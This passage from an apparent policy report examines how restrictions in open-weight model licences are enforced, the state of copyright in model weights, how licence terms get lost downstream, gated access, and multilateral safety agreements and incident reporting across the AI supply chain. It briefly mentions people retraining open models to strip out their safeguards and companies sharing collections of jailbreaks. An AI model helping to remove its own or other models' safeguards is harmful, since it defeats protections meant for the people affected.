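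Until it does, the exclusion stands, but it is narrower than the one Hegseth announced. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in the spring that companies could do business with Anthropic and still work for the military, as long as they did not use its products in Pentagon work on the systems covered by the designation. An integrator that builds on Claude can therefore keep its private customers, but needs a second model for Pentagon work on those systems.

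## Attaching restrictions to models anyone can download

An integrator can download an open-weight model, such as a version of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and run it on its own computers instead of buying access through a host. The developer then has no account to suspend, sees no traffic, and may never learn that the integrator exists. If the developer wants doctors to check every note, it has to put that rule in the licence that comes with the files.

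### How a licence travels with the files

An open licence is an offer to anyone who has a copy of the model. Suppose the integrator installs the note software, including the model, on the hospital's servers. The hospital needs permission to copy and run the model. Under open licences, the developer typically grants this permission directly, so the hospital and the developer have a licence between them even though they have never been in contact.

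Many licences also require anyone who distributes the model to pass on the licence terms. OpenRAIL-M, a behavioural-use licence from the BigScience research project, requires distributors to include its use restrictions as enforceable terms in their own agreements and to give recipients a copy of the licence. Distribution includes providing access over the internet, so an integrator must put the restrictions in its contract with a hospital that uses the software in a browser. The hospital does not copy the model and so needs no licence for it, which means that only this contract can bind it.

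The developer can also reserve the right to withdraw permission to use the model. Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta may terminate the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta cannot delete a copy on someone else's server, so it would need the user's cooperation or a court order.

The table compares these two licences with Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence.

| | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 licence | Apache 2.0 |
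|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | A list attached to the licence | A separate acceptable-use policy that the licence makes binding | None |
| Rule closest to the clinic | No medical advice or interpretation of medical results | No unlicensed practice of medicine | None |
| Duties when passing the model on | Put the restrictions in the new agreement and supply the licence | Supply the licence, keep a notice file and display "Built with Llama" | Supply the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files |
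| Ending the permission | No general right to terminate, but the developer may restrict use that breaks the licence | Meta may terminate for any breach | Only the patent permission ends, if the user brings a patent claim over the work |

Software that suggests diagnoses probably breaks OpenRAIL-M's ban on medical advice even if a doctor reviews every suggestion, but Llama's policy seems to allow it as long as a licensed doctor is in charge. Llama 4 is also restricted by location. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes, Meta's terms have withheld rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the EU, while letting people there use products that contain them. A French hospital could therefore buy software built on such a model from an American integrator, though a French integrator could not build it.

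### Which models use which licence

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, including Llama's, and 3.4% were versions of Google's Gemma, which had a separate use policy.

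Restrictions are less common among models in general. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences, in which they include company licences such as Llama's, covered 12.1%, and open-source licences covered 61.5%.

Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but publishes a usage policy on its website. Neither the licence nor the models' Hugging Face pages mention the policy. Chae and colleagues doubt that a policy like this binds anyone, because users have not agreed to it and may not know about it, and Apache 2.0 has already given them broad permission with no limits on use. An integrator could therefore comply with the licence without ever seeing Alibaba's safety rules.

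Developers also change their licence terms. McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion, an image model, moved from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back. DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions and the later R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Terms can also differ within a model family. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, warns that some Mistral models require a separate licence for commercial supply, and that a cloud provider's standard terms do not replace it.

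The integrator therefore has to check the licence of the exact version it downloads. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) lists other terms a licence may contain, including limits on the volume of use, branding requirements and bans on using the model to train a competitor. Many of these terms protect the developer's business rather than patients.

### Conditions and promises

A licence term can be a promise or a condition. A promise obliges the user to do something in return for the model. A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who ignores it is copying without permission. Promises and conditions can have almost the same wording. "You will credit the author" is a promise, while "you may copy this provided that you credit the author" is a condition.

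A US appeals court applied this distinction in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways. Katzer's company had copied files without giving the credit the licence required. The trial court treated this as a broken promise and refused to order the company to stop. The appeals court held that the terms were conditions, so breaking them could be copyright infringement.

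When a user breaks a promise to a developer, a court normally awards the money the developer lost, but a developer that gives its model away loses little when a hospital skips its checks. If the user infringes the developer's copyright, a court can order the user to stop, and US law allows statutory damages without proof of loss if the owner registered the work in time.

A user can also infringe copyright without having agreed to any terms. Chambers' guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), whose US chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, notes that intent and knowledge are irrelevant to liability. A hospital that received a copyrighted model without its licence could therefore infringe without knowing it. Henderson and Lemley write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." A condition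 backed by copyright would solve the privity problem because it could be enforced against people who never signed a contract.

Rules about conduct are harder to turn into conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, another US appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves something copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying. A duty to credit the author of a copy easily meets that test, but a duty to have a doctor read the notes has little to do with copying, so a court might treat it as a promise even if the licence calls it a condition.

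### Does copyright cover the weights?

All of this assumes that the developer has a copyright in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not. US copyright protects what people create, and although the developer selects the data and the training method, an automated process sets the weights. The weights are also functional, and copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation.

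Copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that nobody can read. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas no human-written text lies behind the weights. They also doubt that the developer's choice of training data is creative enough to support a copyright claim, since many developers start from much the same copy of the web. Copyright probably does protect the program that loads the weights, but users can easily replace that program.

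According to Chambers, no US court had squarely held by mid-2026 that copyright protects model weights, and developers relied mainly on trade secrets and contracts. Trade-secret law protects only information that is not generally known, so it does not cover weights that anyone can download.

The EU's database right is another possible basis for restrictions. It rewards substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024) suggests that weights might qualify. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so it might help Mistral but not Meta or Alibaba. Even Mistral might have trouble relying on it, because the right covers only collections of independent items, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

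The remaining way to enforce the restrictions is through contract law. Henderson and Lemley report that most US courts hold users to a website's terms merely because they used the site. They also expect courts to be more likely to enforce restrictions on harmful uses, which have good policy reasons behind them, than bans on building competing models. A court could still hold that federal copyright law overrides such terms, because they give the developer control over something copyright leaves free.

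Privity is still an obstacle. If the integrator clicks "I accept" and then gives the model to another company without the terms, the developer may have a claim against the integrator but probably not against the other company. Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks are unlikely to help, because the developer has published the files.

Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models. The new licence would cover other legal rights as well as copyright, and would attach an acceptable-use policy. This would remove the conflict between Qwen's licence and its usage policy and give users clearer notice of the rules. It would not give the developer any right against strangers that the law does not already provide.

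Some other licence writers set no limits on use. One example is the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW 1.1, released in May 2026, which TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes as the latest attempt to deal with the poor fit between software licences and models. Its termination clause, which reviewers at the Open Source Initiative debated in the mailing-list thread *For Approval*, takes effect when a user brings certain claims against the licensor, so it does nothing to stop misuse.

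### What happens to the terms downstream

These legal questions matter less if the terms disappear before they reach the next user. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) at Queen's University in Canada measured how often this happens. They followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. They took the datasets and models from Hugging Face and found the applications by searching code on the software-sharing site GitHub. They then sorted the declared licences into categories and compared them at each step.

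In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the dataset, model and application had no declared licence. Of the 87,639 chains with a licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one licence category. Machine-learning licences, which include OpenRAIL and Llama's licence, carried over in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. If the two steps were independent, about 2% of these licences would carry over through both. By comparison, the four-company example's assumption that each contract had a 90% chance of containing a clause looks very optimistic.

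StarCoder, a model that writes code, is typical. It has a behavioural-use licence, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence dropped it. Applications that dropped a machine-learning licence usually replaced it with a permissive one. Copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, survived more often, with 39% carried over from model to application. Jewitt and colleagues point out that application programmers have used copyleft for decades and have tools to check it, while no standard tool handles a ban on surveillance or medical decisions.

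Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. This is limited evidence of compliance, because most applications on GitHub have a permissive licence anyway. If a programmer chooses the MIT licence out of habit and the dataset happens to have the same licence, the study counts it as surviving.

Even permissive licences have conditions, and few publishers meet them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked the licence files in 28,724 chains where the dataset, model and application were all labelled with a permissive licence. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Among applications using models that had the proper text and copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Copying a text file is much easier than supervising doctors, so compliance is unlikely to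 be better for a licence that requires supervision.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, compared the licences of popular models with those of the applications that used them. It found a conflict, and so an apparent violation, in 128,568 of 362,424 cases (35.5%). Most of these were applications with a permissive licence built on a model with a machine-learning licence.

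The result depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate drops to 3.2% with the European Commission's table of compatible licences and to 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those tables omit the special terms of machine-learning licences, which usually require an application to include the original terms. That is a good reason to prefer their count, but the rate varies more than tenfold between methods, so 35.5% is not a reliable estimate of the share of developers breaking the law. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) used another method and found conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains.

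All of these studies examine licences, not conduct, and whether an application has kept the model's licence label doesn't show whether its users obey the restrictions. The label on GitHub also describes the application's own code, which can lawfully have a different licence from the model's. Many small programs contain no model, only an instruction to download one from Hugging Face, where the user can still find the original terms. The 4.2% figure is therefore better evidence of what users are likely to see than of their legal obligations.

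The sample is also unusual because the July study could build chains only from the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training data. The developers of those models may be more or less careful than average. The study also counts popular datasets many times, and 4,849 of its chains start with Wikipedia. Commercial hospital software rarely appears on GitHub, so an integrator with lawyers and large customers may do better than these figures suggest.

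Nobody has comparable data on whether users obey the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking this "severely lacking". A code scanner can find a program that loads a restricted model, but it cannot detect whether a doctor reads the output.

### What licensors do about breaches

The best-known recent dispute was about credit. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5's licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name. Yuskeselieva's *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* recounts that an independent developer found the connection within hours in data that Cursor's service returned. A Cursor co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed its use of Kimi K2.5.

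Moonshot did not sue. It called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership" and expressed support for open models. Moonshot may have agreed to different terms in advance, in which case there may have been no breach. An outsider discovered the missing credit, and the two companies settled the matter through public statements.

The same month, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the MIT licence file, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* (2026). Recording Law mentions a public backlash but no action by DeepSeek.

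Breaches of use restrictions are more serious and harder to remedy. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early version of Meta's Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy, which prohibits military applications. It could do little more, because the researchers already had the model's files.

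Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. They suggest that developers may be wary of winning such a case. Many trained their models on websites whose terms forbade it, so a ruling that made online terms easier to enforce could be used against them.

Public authorities have sometimes sued over harm involving open models. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that make fake nude images of real people. The complaint described people modifying open image models for this purpose, but it relied on California's unfair-competition law, not on any licence. Henderson and Lemley prefer to rely on public law, with legislatures deciding which uses of AI are unacceptable, partly because private terms can also discourage honest research and competition.

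This is a strong argument for prohibitions that everyone should obey. It is weaker for a developer's warning that its own model is unreliable on drug doses for children, because no legislature will write a statute about one model's weaknesses. A licence can pass on such a warning, and an integrator that sells to hospitals has good reason to follow it. If the integrator ignores the warning and a child is harmed, the licence would be evidence against it in a negligence case, even if the developer could not have enforced the licence.

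### What a gate adds

On Hugging Face, a developer can require users to log in, give their contact details and accept the licence before they download a model. The developer can grant access automatically or approve each request itself.

The click has some legal value. Chae and colleagues note that US courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, so a recorded acceptance gives the developer a firmer contract with an identifiable company. The contact list may be more useful, because if the developer discovers that its model leaves out allergies, it can write to every integrator that downloaded it. Without a gate, it can only post a notice that integrators may not read.

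Jewitt and colleagues advise anyone who needs downstream users to comply to combine the licence with a contract or gated access. But a gate controls only the first download. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had put the weights on the open internet. Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the leaked files, and GitHub took the program down, but by then people around the world had copies.

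Gates also deter some legitimate users, who may not want to give their names or wait for approval, so it makes sense to reserve stricter gates for more dangerous models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers decide how openly to release a model according to its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. A model with a slightly higher error rate in clinical notes might need only a click and an email address. If a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer may do better not to publish the weights, because they can't be recalled once the wrong person gets past the gate.

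Developers can also build some protection into the model before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from the training data prevents misuse more robustly. But it reports that people have retrained many open-weight models to disable their safeguards, and it calls the available protections immature.

Besides running gates, platforms could help users spot licence conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to show the licences of a model's datasets next to its own and to warn users when they conflict. Platforms could start with the few popular datasets that cause most of the confusion. Among datasets without a licence, the top 10% account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on one acquires a definite licence. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could also remove models after repeated, documented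 misuse, or make them harder to find.

### Could a multilateral agreement reach downloaders?

Someone who can download a model does not need to join a multilateral agreement to use it, and malicious users would not join in any case. The developer's best means of persuasion is to refuse to sell hosted access to an integrator that rejects a shared duty, but it cannot withhold a model it has already published.

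The agreement could still be worthwhile if it focused on the organisations that most copies pass through. Developers, sharing platforms and hosts could agree to display the original restrictions with every modified version, to ask for contact details in the same form, and to remove a model everywhere when one of them finds it dangerous. Joint removal would help because a customer refused by one company acting alone can go to another. Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, seven companies were offering it through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models (Willison, 2026).

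Early access to test results, help with installation or longer support for old versions could make membership attractive. Warnings about dangerous faults should still go to everyone.

The hospital has more power over the integrator than the developer does, because the integrator wants to be paid. The hospital can require the integrator to name the exact model and version, attach the licence and promise to follow its restrictions. That promise is an ordinary contract term, so it binds the integrator even if copyright does not cover the weights. The hospital could also insist on models from developers that have joined the agreement, which would give integrators a commercial reason to choose those models.

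The contract should also say who takes over the work that a developer or host would otherwise do. An integrator that runs a downloaded model has to watch for new versions, keep its own logs and test the model itself, because the licence probably offers the model "as is" and promises no support. It also cannot count on anyone upstream to fix a fault. If it sells to the US government, it may have to check the model's origin as well. For a small integrator, a free model may cost more to use safely than a hosted one.

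## Drafting one agreement for the whole chain

A multilateral agreement would let the developer and the hospital make promises to each other directly, whether the model is hosted or downloadable. Companies that send personal data abroad and firms that trade derivatives already use contracts that a newcomer can join by signing a form, so the agreement's drafters can copy a good deal from them.

### Counting the contracts

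A multilateral agreement doesn't reduce paperwork if duties run only between trading partners. Suppose one developer sells its model through two hosts to ten integrators, which together supply 200 hospitals. If each host, integrator and hospital has only one supplier, the chain needs 212 contracts, one for each of them. A single agreement needs 213 signatures, including the developer's, and the organisations still need the 212 contracts to set prices and service terms.

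A single agreement saves contracts when duties have to run between organisations that don't trade with each other. Direct promises between every pair would take 22,578 contracts, but that figure exaggerates the benefit because 19,900 of the pairs consist of two hospitals, which rarely need to promise each other anything. A more realistic plan would connect each organisation to everyone above it in its own branch. Each hospital would have separate contracts with its integrator, its host and the developer, each integrator with its host and the developer, and each host with the developer. This would take 622 contracts, of which 212 already exist, leaving 410 to sign. A single agreement would cover the same duties with 213 signatures.

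A single agreement is also less vulnerable to gaps than the chain in which a clause reached the hospital only 73% of the time. If the developer and 90% of hospitals join, a duty between them covers that 90%, even where the integrator has not joined.

### The docking clause

The EU publishes a standard contract for sending personal data to countries that may not protect it well enough. An integrator that uses a host outside Europe may already have signed it. The contract, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021), has an optional "docking clause" (Clause 7) that lets a new party join at any time, as a sender or a receiver of data, by filling in the appendix and signing the list of parties. The new party then has the rights and duties of that role, but none from before it joined.

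The contract has four modules for different relationships, such as a hospital sending data to a company that processes it on the hospital's behalf. The parties pick the modules that fit and can't alter the wording, but they may add safeguards that don't contradict it. A receiver that wants to pass the data to another company outside the EU must generally get that company to sign as well, or show that the protection continues in some other way. This rule works like a flow-down clause, but it can also add new parties to the contract.

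Under the docking clause, a newcomer needs "the agreement of the Parties" to join. That is easy to get among three companies, but the next hospital to join the example chain would need 213 consents. An agreement for the whole chain should therefore have every member consent in advance to anyone who meets the written conditions.

### The ISDA protocols

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association, solved this problem by acting as agent for everyone who joins. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In 2020, many of them referred to LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that was about to disappear, and lacked a workable replacement for it. ISDA had said on the page for an earlier protocol that amending such contracts through bilateral negotiation would take "significant time and expense".

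To join the ISDA (2020) protocol, a firm signs a standard letter and uploads it to ISDA's website. The letter amends every covered contract between that firm and any other firm that has sent one. Nobody can add conditions, and ISDA treats a letter that breaks the rules as void. ISDA publishes the letters so everyone can see who has joined. Two firms can agree in writing to exclude a particular contract. A firm that changes its mind can keep the protocol from applying to its contracts with firms that join later, but it can't undo amendments already made.

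Firms signed up slowly at first and then very quickly. ISDA's *A Major Milestone for Benchmark Reform* (2020) reports that 257 firms signed up in the two weeks before the launch in October 2020. The total was just over 5,900 on 14 January 2021 (ISDA, *Countdown to New Fallbacks*, 2021) and more than 12,000 when the changes took effect on 25 January (O'Malia, *A Big Milestone for Benchmark Reform*, 2021), so roughly half of the firms joined in the last eleven days. There are about 72 million possible pairs among 12,000 firms. Only a small fraction of those pairs trade with each other, but lawyers still could not have amended all their contracts one by one in three months.

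The 2020 protocol only changes contracts that firms already have with each other, which limits its use for an AI supply chain. One letter from each of the 213 organisations could put the same safety terms into all 212 existing contracts, but the hospital would still have no contract with the developer. The drafters therefore need a docking clause to create the new duties, and something like a protocol to remove conflicting terms from the old contracts. If Cohere joined, for example, the protocol could exempt members' safety tests from the company's ban on benchmarking.

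### Going through the parts

**Who may join.** It makes sense to define the group by the use, such as software that writes clinical notes, because a group built around one model would lose integrators when they switched models. Any developer, host, integrator or hospital involved in that use could join if it named a safety contact and accepted the text. JD Supra's *ISDA has launched the ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol* noted that ISDA opened its protocol to non-members, and the case for doing so is even stronger for a safety agreement.

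Each role needs its own schedule of duties, like the modules in the data contract. The developer's schedule might cover testing and notice of model changes, while the integrator's might set an error limit for the finished product. A company such as Google, which both develops and hosts models, would accept two schedules.

The text also has to specify who can claim under each duty. If the developer owes notice of model changes to all members and sends it a day late, 212 organisations have a claim. The agreement could let any member demand that the developer perform the duty, but limit compensation to those that suffered a loss.

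The EU's data contract goes further and gives people whose data is transferred the right to enforce many of its clauses, even though they didn't sign it. The agreement could give patients a similar right to enforce the duty to warn. Suppliers would resist this, and patients may already have claims in negligence or product liability, so drafters could reasonably leave it out of a first version.

**Accession.** Members would sign a standard letter without conditions, and a public register would list them with their roles. No firm wants to be the only signatory, so the agreement could take effect once the developer, both hosts and seven integrators had signed. ISDA's two-week period before the launch is also worth copying. It let firms commit without having their names announced, so none had to be first in public.

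**Precedence over existing contracts.** The EU's data contract prevails over any related agreement between the same parties, whether older or newer, while ISDA's protocol allows any pair to opt out. An opt-out would be dangerous for safety duties, because a strong supplier could include one in its standard terms. The agreement should prevail on safety and let two members change its safety terms between themselves only to make them stricter. It can't remove the rights of a company that hasn't joined. It should also give way to mandatory law and to clauses that a government customer imposes, such as GSA's. Otherwise a government-run hospital could be subject to two texts that each override the other.

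**Amendment.** Members can agree in advance to be bound by changes that others make later, as long as they know the procedure. A technical committee could update report formats or lists of test cases on 30 days' notice. New duties should require a vote, and an outvoted member should have time to leave before a new duty applies to it.

The voting rule determines who controls the agreement. If each member had one vote, 200 hospitals could impose any cost they liked on the other 13 members. If votes followed revenue, the developer and hosts would probably decide everything. A compromise is to count votes separately for each of the four roles and require a majority in three of them. The developer could then be outvoted, but it would still have something close to a veto in practice, because it could walk out and an agreement about its model would be worth little without it.

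The agreement needs a governing body to keep the register, send out notices and organise votes. Suppose this costs €2 million a year. Equal shares would be about €9,400 each, which is little for a cloud company but enough to deter a small hospital. Charging the developer and both hosts €400,000 each, integrators €40,000 each and hospitals €2,000 each would raise the same total. But three companies would then provide 60% of the money, and the body's staff might hesitate to investigate them. Fixing fees for several years and collecting them in advance would reduce that pressure.

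**Information handling.** According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members of this industry group of six large AI companies may use what they learn from one another only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. Integrators would want the same limit, since a developer that received their error rates could use them to design a competing product. Patients' words should stay out of the shared system unless an investigation requires them.

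Under three bilateral contracts, one dispute about a missing allergy can end up in three different courts. If all members accept the same arbitration clause, one tribunal can hear the developer, host, integrator and hospital together. Narrow technical questions, such as whether a model version exceeded the error limit, could go to an independent expert who has two weeks to answer. Members should keep performing their safety duties during a dispute, so that a developer doesn't withhold a warning from a hospital it is arguing with.

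**Expulsion and exit.** Expelling a hospital can hurt patients, because a hospital that has stopped checking notes needs warnings more than other hospitals do. The governing body should therefore start by suspending the member's votes and access to shared test recordings, and the developer should keep sending warnings about dangerous faults even after expulsion. A member that leaves should give perhaps six months' notice, and its confidentiality duties and any claims that have already arisen should survive. ISDA similarly doesn't let a firm undo past amendments, because other firms have relied on them.

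### What AI companies have already signed

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the closest existing thing to a multilateral safety contract in AI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) reports that all its members have signed. The agreement lets them share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that leaves allergies out of notes. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and that this has helped them make their models safer. It gives no figures, and nobody outside the forum can easily check the claim.

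Members share information voluntarily, and the forum's public accounts describe no remedy against a member that doesn't share. The limits on using shared information look more like ordinary contract terms, which members could probably enforce against one another.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice differs because it is backed by law. Developers may follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must normally give integrators the necessary documentation within 14 days of a request. The code isn't a contract with the integrators, so an integrator that gets no reply would probably have to complain to the AI Office. In the summer of 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused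 to sign.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises are more demanding than anything in the forum's agreement, but the companies made them to the public and gave nobody a contractual right to enforce them.

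The newest text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding", with room for legislation later.

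| Instrument | Signatories | To whom they owe the duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (2025) | Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | One another | Probably possible for limits on using information; sharing itself is voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Developers of general-purpose models | The AI Office, with documentation for integrators | The AI Office enforces the AI Act, including by fines, since August 2026 |
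| Seoul commitments (2024) | Sixteen AI companies at first | The public in general | Reputation only |
| White House Accord (2026) | Five developers and Nvidia | The US government and the public, at most | "Morally binding" |

None of these instruments binds developers, integrators and deployers together. The forum's agreement includes some hosts, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud services, but no hospitals or independent integrators. Companies may have signed a broader agreement in private. Groups already make joint contracts for other AI work. Montinaro (2024) notes in *Responsible data sharing for AI* that contracts for sharing training data range from simple two-party deals to complex multilateral agreements.

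A broad group can form quickly if it asks little of its members. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes shared technical standards for AI agents, had 305 members less than a year after its launch, including the Royal Bank of Canada and several infrastructure companies. Its membership covers more of the supply chain than the forum's, but its announcement mentions no duty to report accidents or run tests.

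### Objections to a single agreement

Changing a text that 213 organisations have signed could be slow. ISDA mostly avoids this problem by publishing something new and leaving the old text alone. ISDA's *Protocols* lists a 2021 framework for replacement interest rates that has kept gaining modules, including two in 2025. Firms that need a module can adopt it without waiting for the rest. The drawback is that members end up with different versions, and ISDA has to warn readers that one of its British modules has superseded another. Optional terms for clinical software could work this way, but the duty to warn should stay the same for everyone.

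Bilateral contracts can also be slow, because a hospital's copy of a usage policy can go out of date and need replacing. When the European Commission replaced its data contract in June 2021, it gave companies almost nineteen months, until 27 December 2022, to update existing contracts, even though the new wording was ready to sign.

A more serious worry is that the agreement can be no stricter than its least willing member will accept. If nine integrators would accept an error limit of 3% and the tenth insists on 10%, the limit will have to be 10% for all ten to sign. The nine could go ahead alone, but if hospitals are spread evenly among the integrators, 20 hospitals would not be covered. Giving the tenth integrator a year to reach 3% is usually better than either option. The members could also set a modest common minimum and publish a higher grade that hospitals could require when they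 buy.

The Frontier Model Forum dealt with this by narrowing the scope of its agreement. It plausibly argues that a narrow scope makes sharing more useful and keeps members taking part. Even so, it took about a year to settle that scope with experts and lawyers from six large companies that all build models. Hospitals and integrators have less in common with a developer than those companies do with each other, so a first agreement for the whole chain should probably cover only two or three duties.

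Large developers could also dominate the governing body. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body without government oversight. It would write standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, and would be modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But US law generally requires brokers to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The planned AI body would have neither advantage, and its enforcement powers were still undecided. If its founders settle the rules before any hospital is represented, hospitals will again be given standard terms they had no part in writing.

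Developers already write the terms in a bilateral chain, so the risk that they would dominate a joint agreement is a weak reason to prefer separate contracts, though it is a reason to design the voting carefully. Ten integrators and 200 hospitals negotiating together are more likely to obtain notice of model changes than any of them alone.

Competition law limits what the companies can agree to. Rivals on a shared committee could use it to fix prices or shut out a competitor, which both EU and US law forbid. The usual precautions are to keep prices, customers and release dates off the agenda, and to have the secretariat combine members' figures before anyone else sees them. EU guidelines from 2023 treat a common standard as normally harmless to competition if anyone can take part, the procedure is open, access is on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A safety agreement is meant to be binding,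 so it fails the last condition, and its members would need to show that its restrictions are necessary and benefit customers. The terms most likely to cause legal problems are a shared payment for retraining the model, because it affects prices, and a joint refusal to supply outsiders. The companies should discuss both with a competition authority before signing.

Some firms will stay out and enjoy the benefits anyway, as the free-riding examples showed. ISDA faced the same risk because its protocols are voluntary and, according to its board, do not change contracts with firms that have not joined. An interviewee in Treasury & Risk's *Derivatives Have a LIBOR Solution* (2021) recalled that people worried most about "asymmetric take-up". Firms holding almost 95% of outstanding swaps by value eventually signed. They had strong reasons to, because LIBOR was ending and their regulators were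 urging them to join.

AI companies have no deadline of that kind yet. The nearest is August 2028, when the AI Act's duty to sign written agreements with suppliers starts to apply to high-risk medical devices. Article 25(4) does not seem to require a separate document for each supplier. If the AI Office confirmed in its model terms that one multilateral agreement is enough, an integrator could meet the requirement by signing that agreement. Integrators that did not sign would have to negotiate with each of their suppliers separately.

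## Reporting incidents across company boundaries

Incident reporting would probably be one of the two or three duties in a first agreement for the whole chain, because the organisation that finds a fault often can't repair it. Suppose a doctor notices that the note software has left out a patient's penicillin allergy. The hospital can correct that note, but the developer may have to retrain the model. Another hospital using different software built on the same model may be filing notes with the same omission.

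### What a reporting clause has to specify

The reporting clause needs to say what triggers a report in terms that staff on a busy ward can recognise. "Any safety incident" leaves each hospital to guess what counts, so examples help, such as a missing allergy or a record of an examination that never took place. Near misses should count too, because the fault is the same whether or not a doctor catches it in time.

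The deadline for reporting an incident could run from when the incident happens, when someone suspects it, or when a company confirms the cause. A deadline that runs from the incident may expire before anyone notices the fault, and one that runs from confirmation lets a company delay its report by investigating slowly. The best starting point is probably when any employee or contractor has good reason to suspect a fault, as long as the first report is allowed to be incomplete.

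The clause should also name the recipient and give an address that someone reads at weekends.

AWS keeps the text from some models for at most 30 days, so if a doctor finds the omission five weeks after the consultation, the host will already have deleted its copy. The integrator should therefore keep its own record of the input, the output, the software settings and the model version. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the paper's survey collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

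Confidentiality terms must protect patients without blocking incident reports. If an integrator has promised to keep the host's technical information secret, the reporting clause must still let the integrator share what others need for safety.

One company has to be responsible for warning other users. The developer is the natural choice for a fault in the model, and the integrator for a fault in its own software. Until someone knows the cause, whoever receives the first report could send a short provisional warning.

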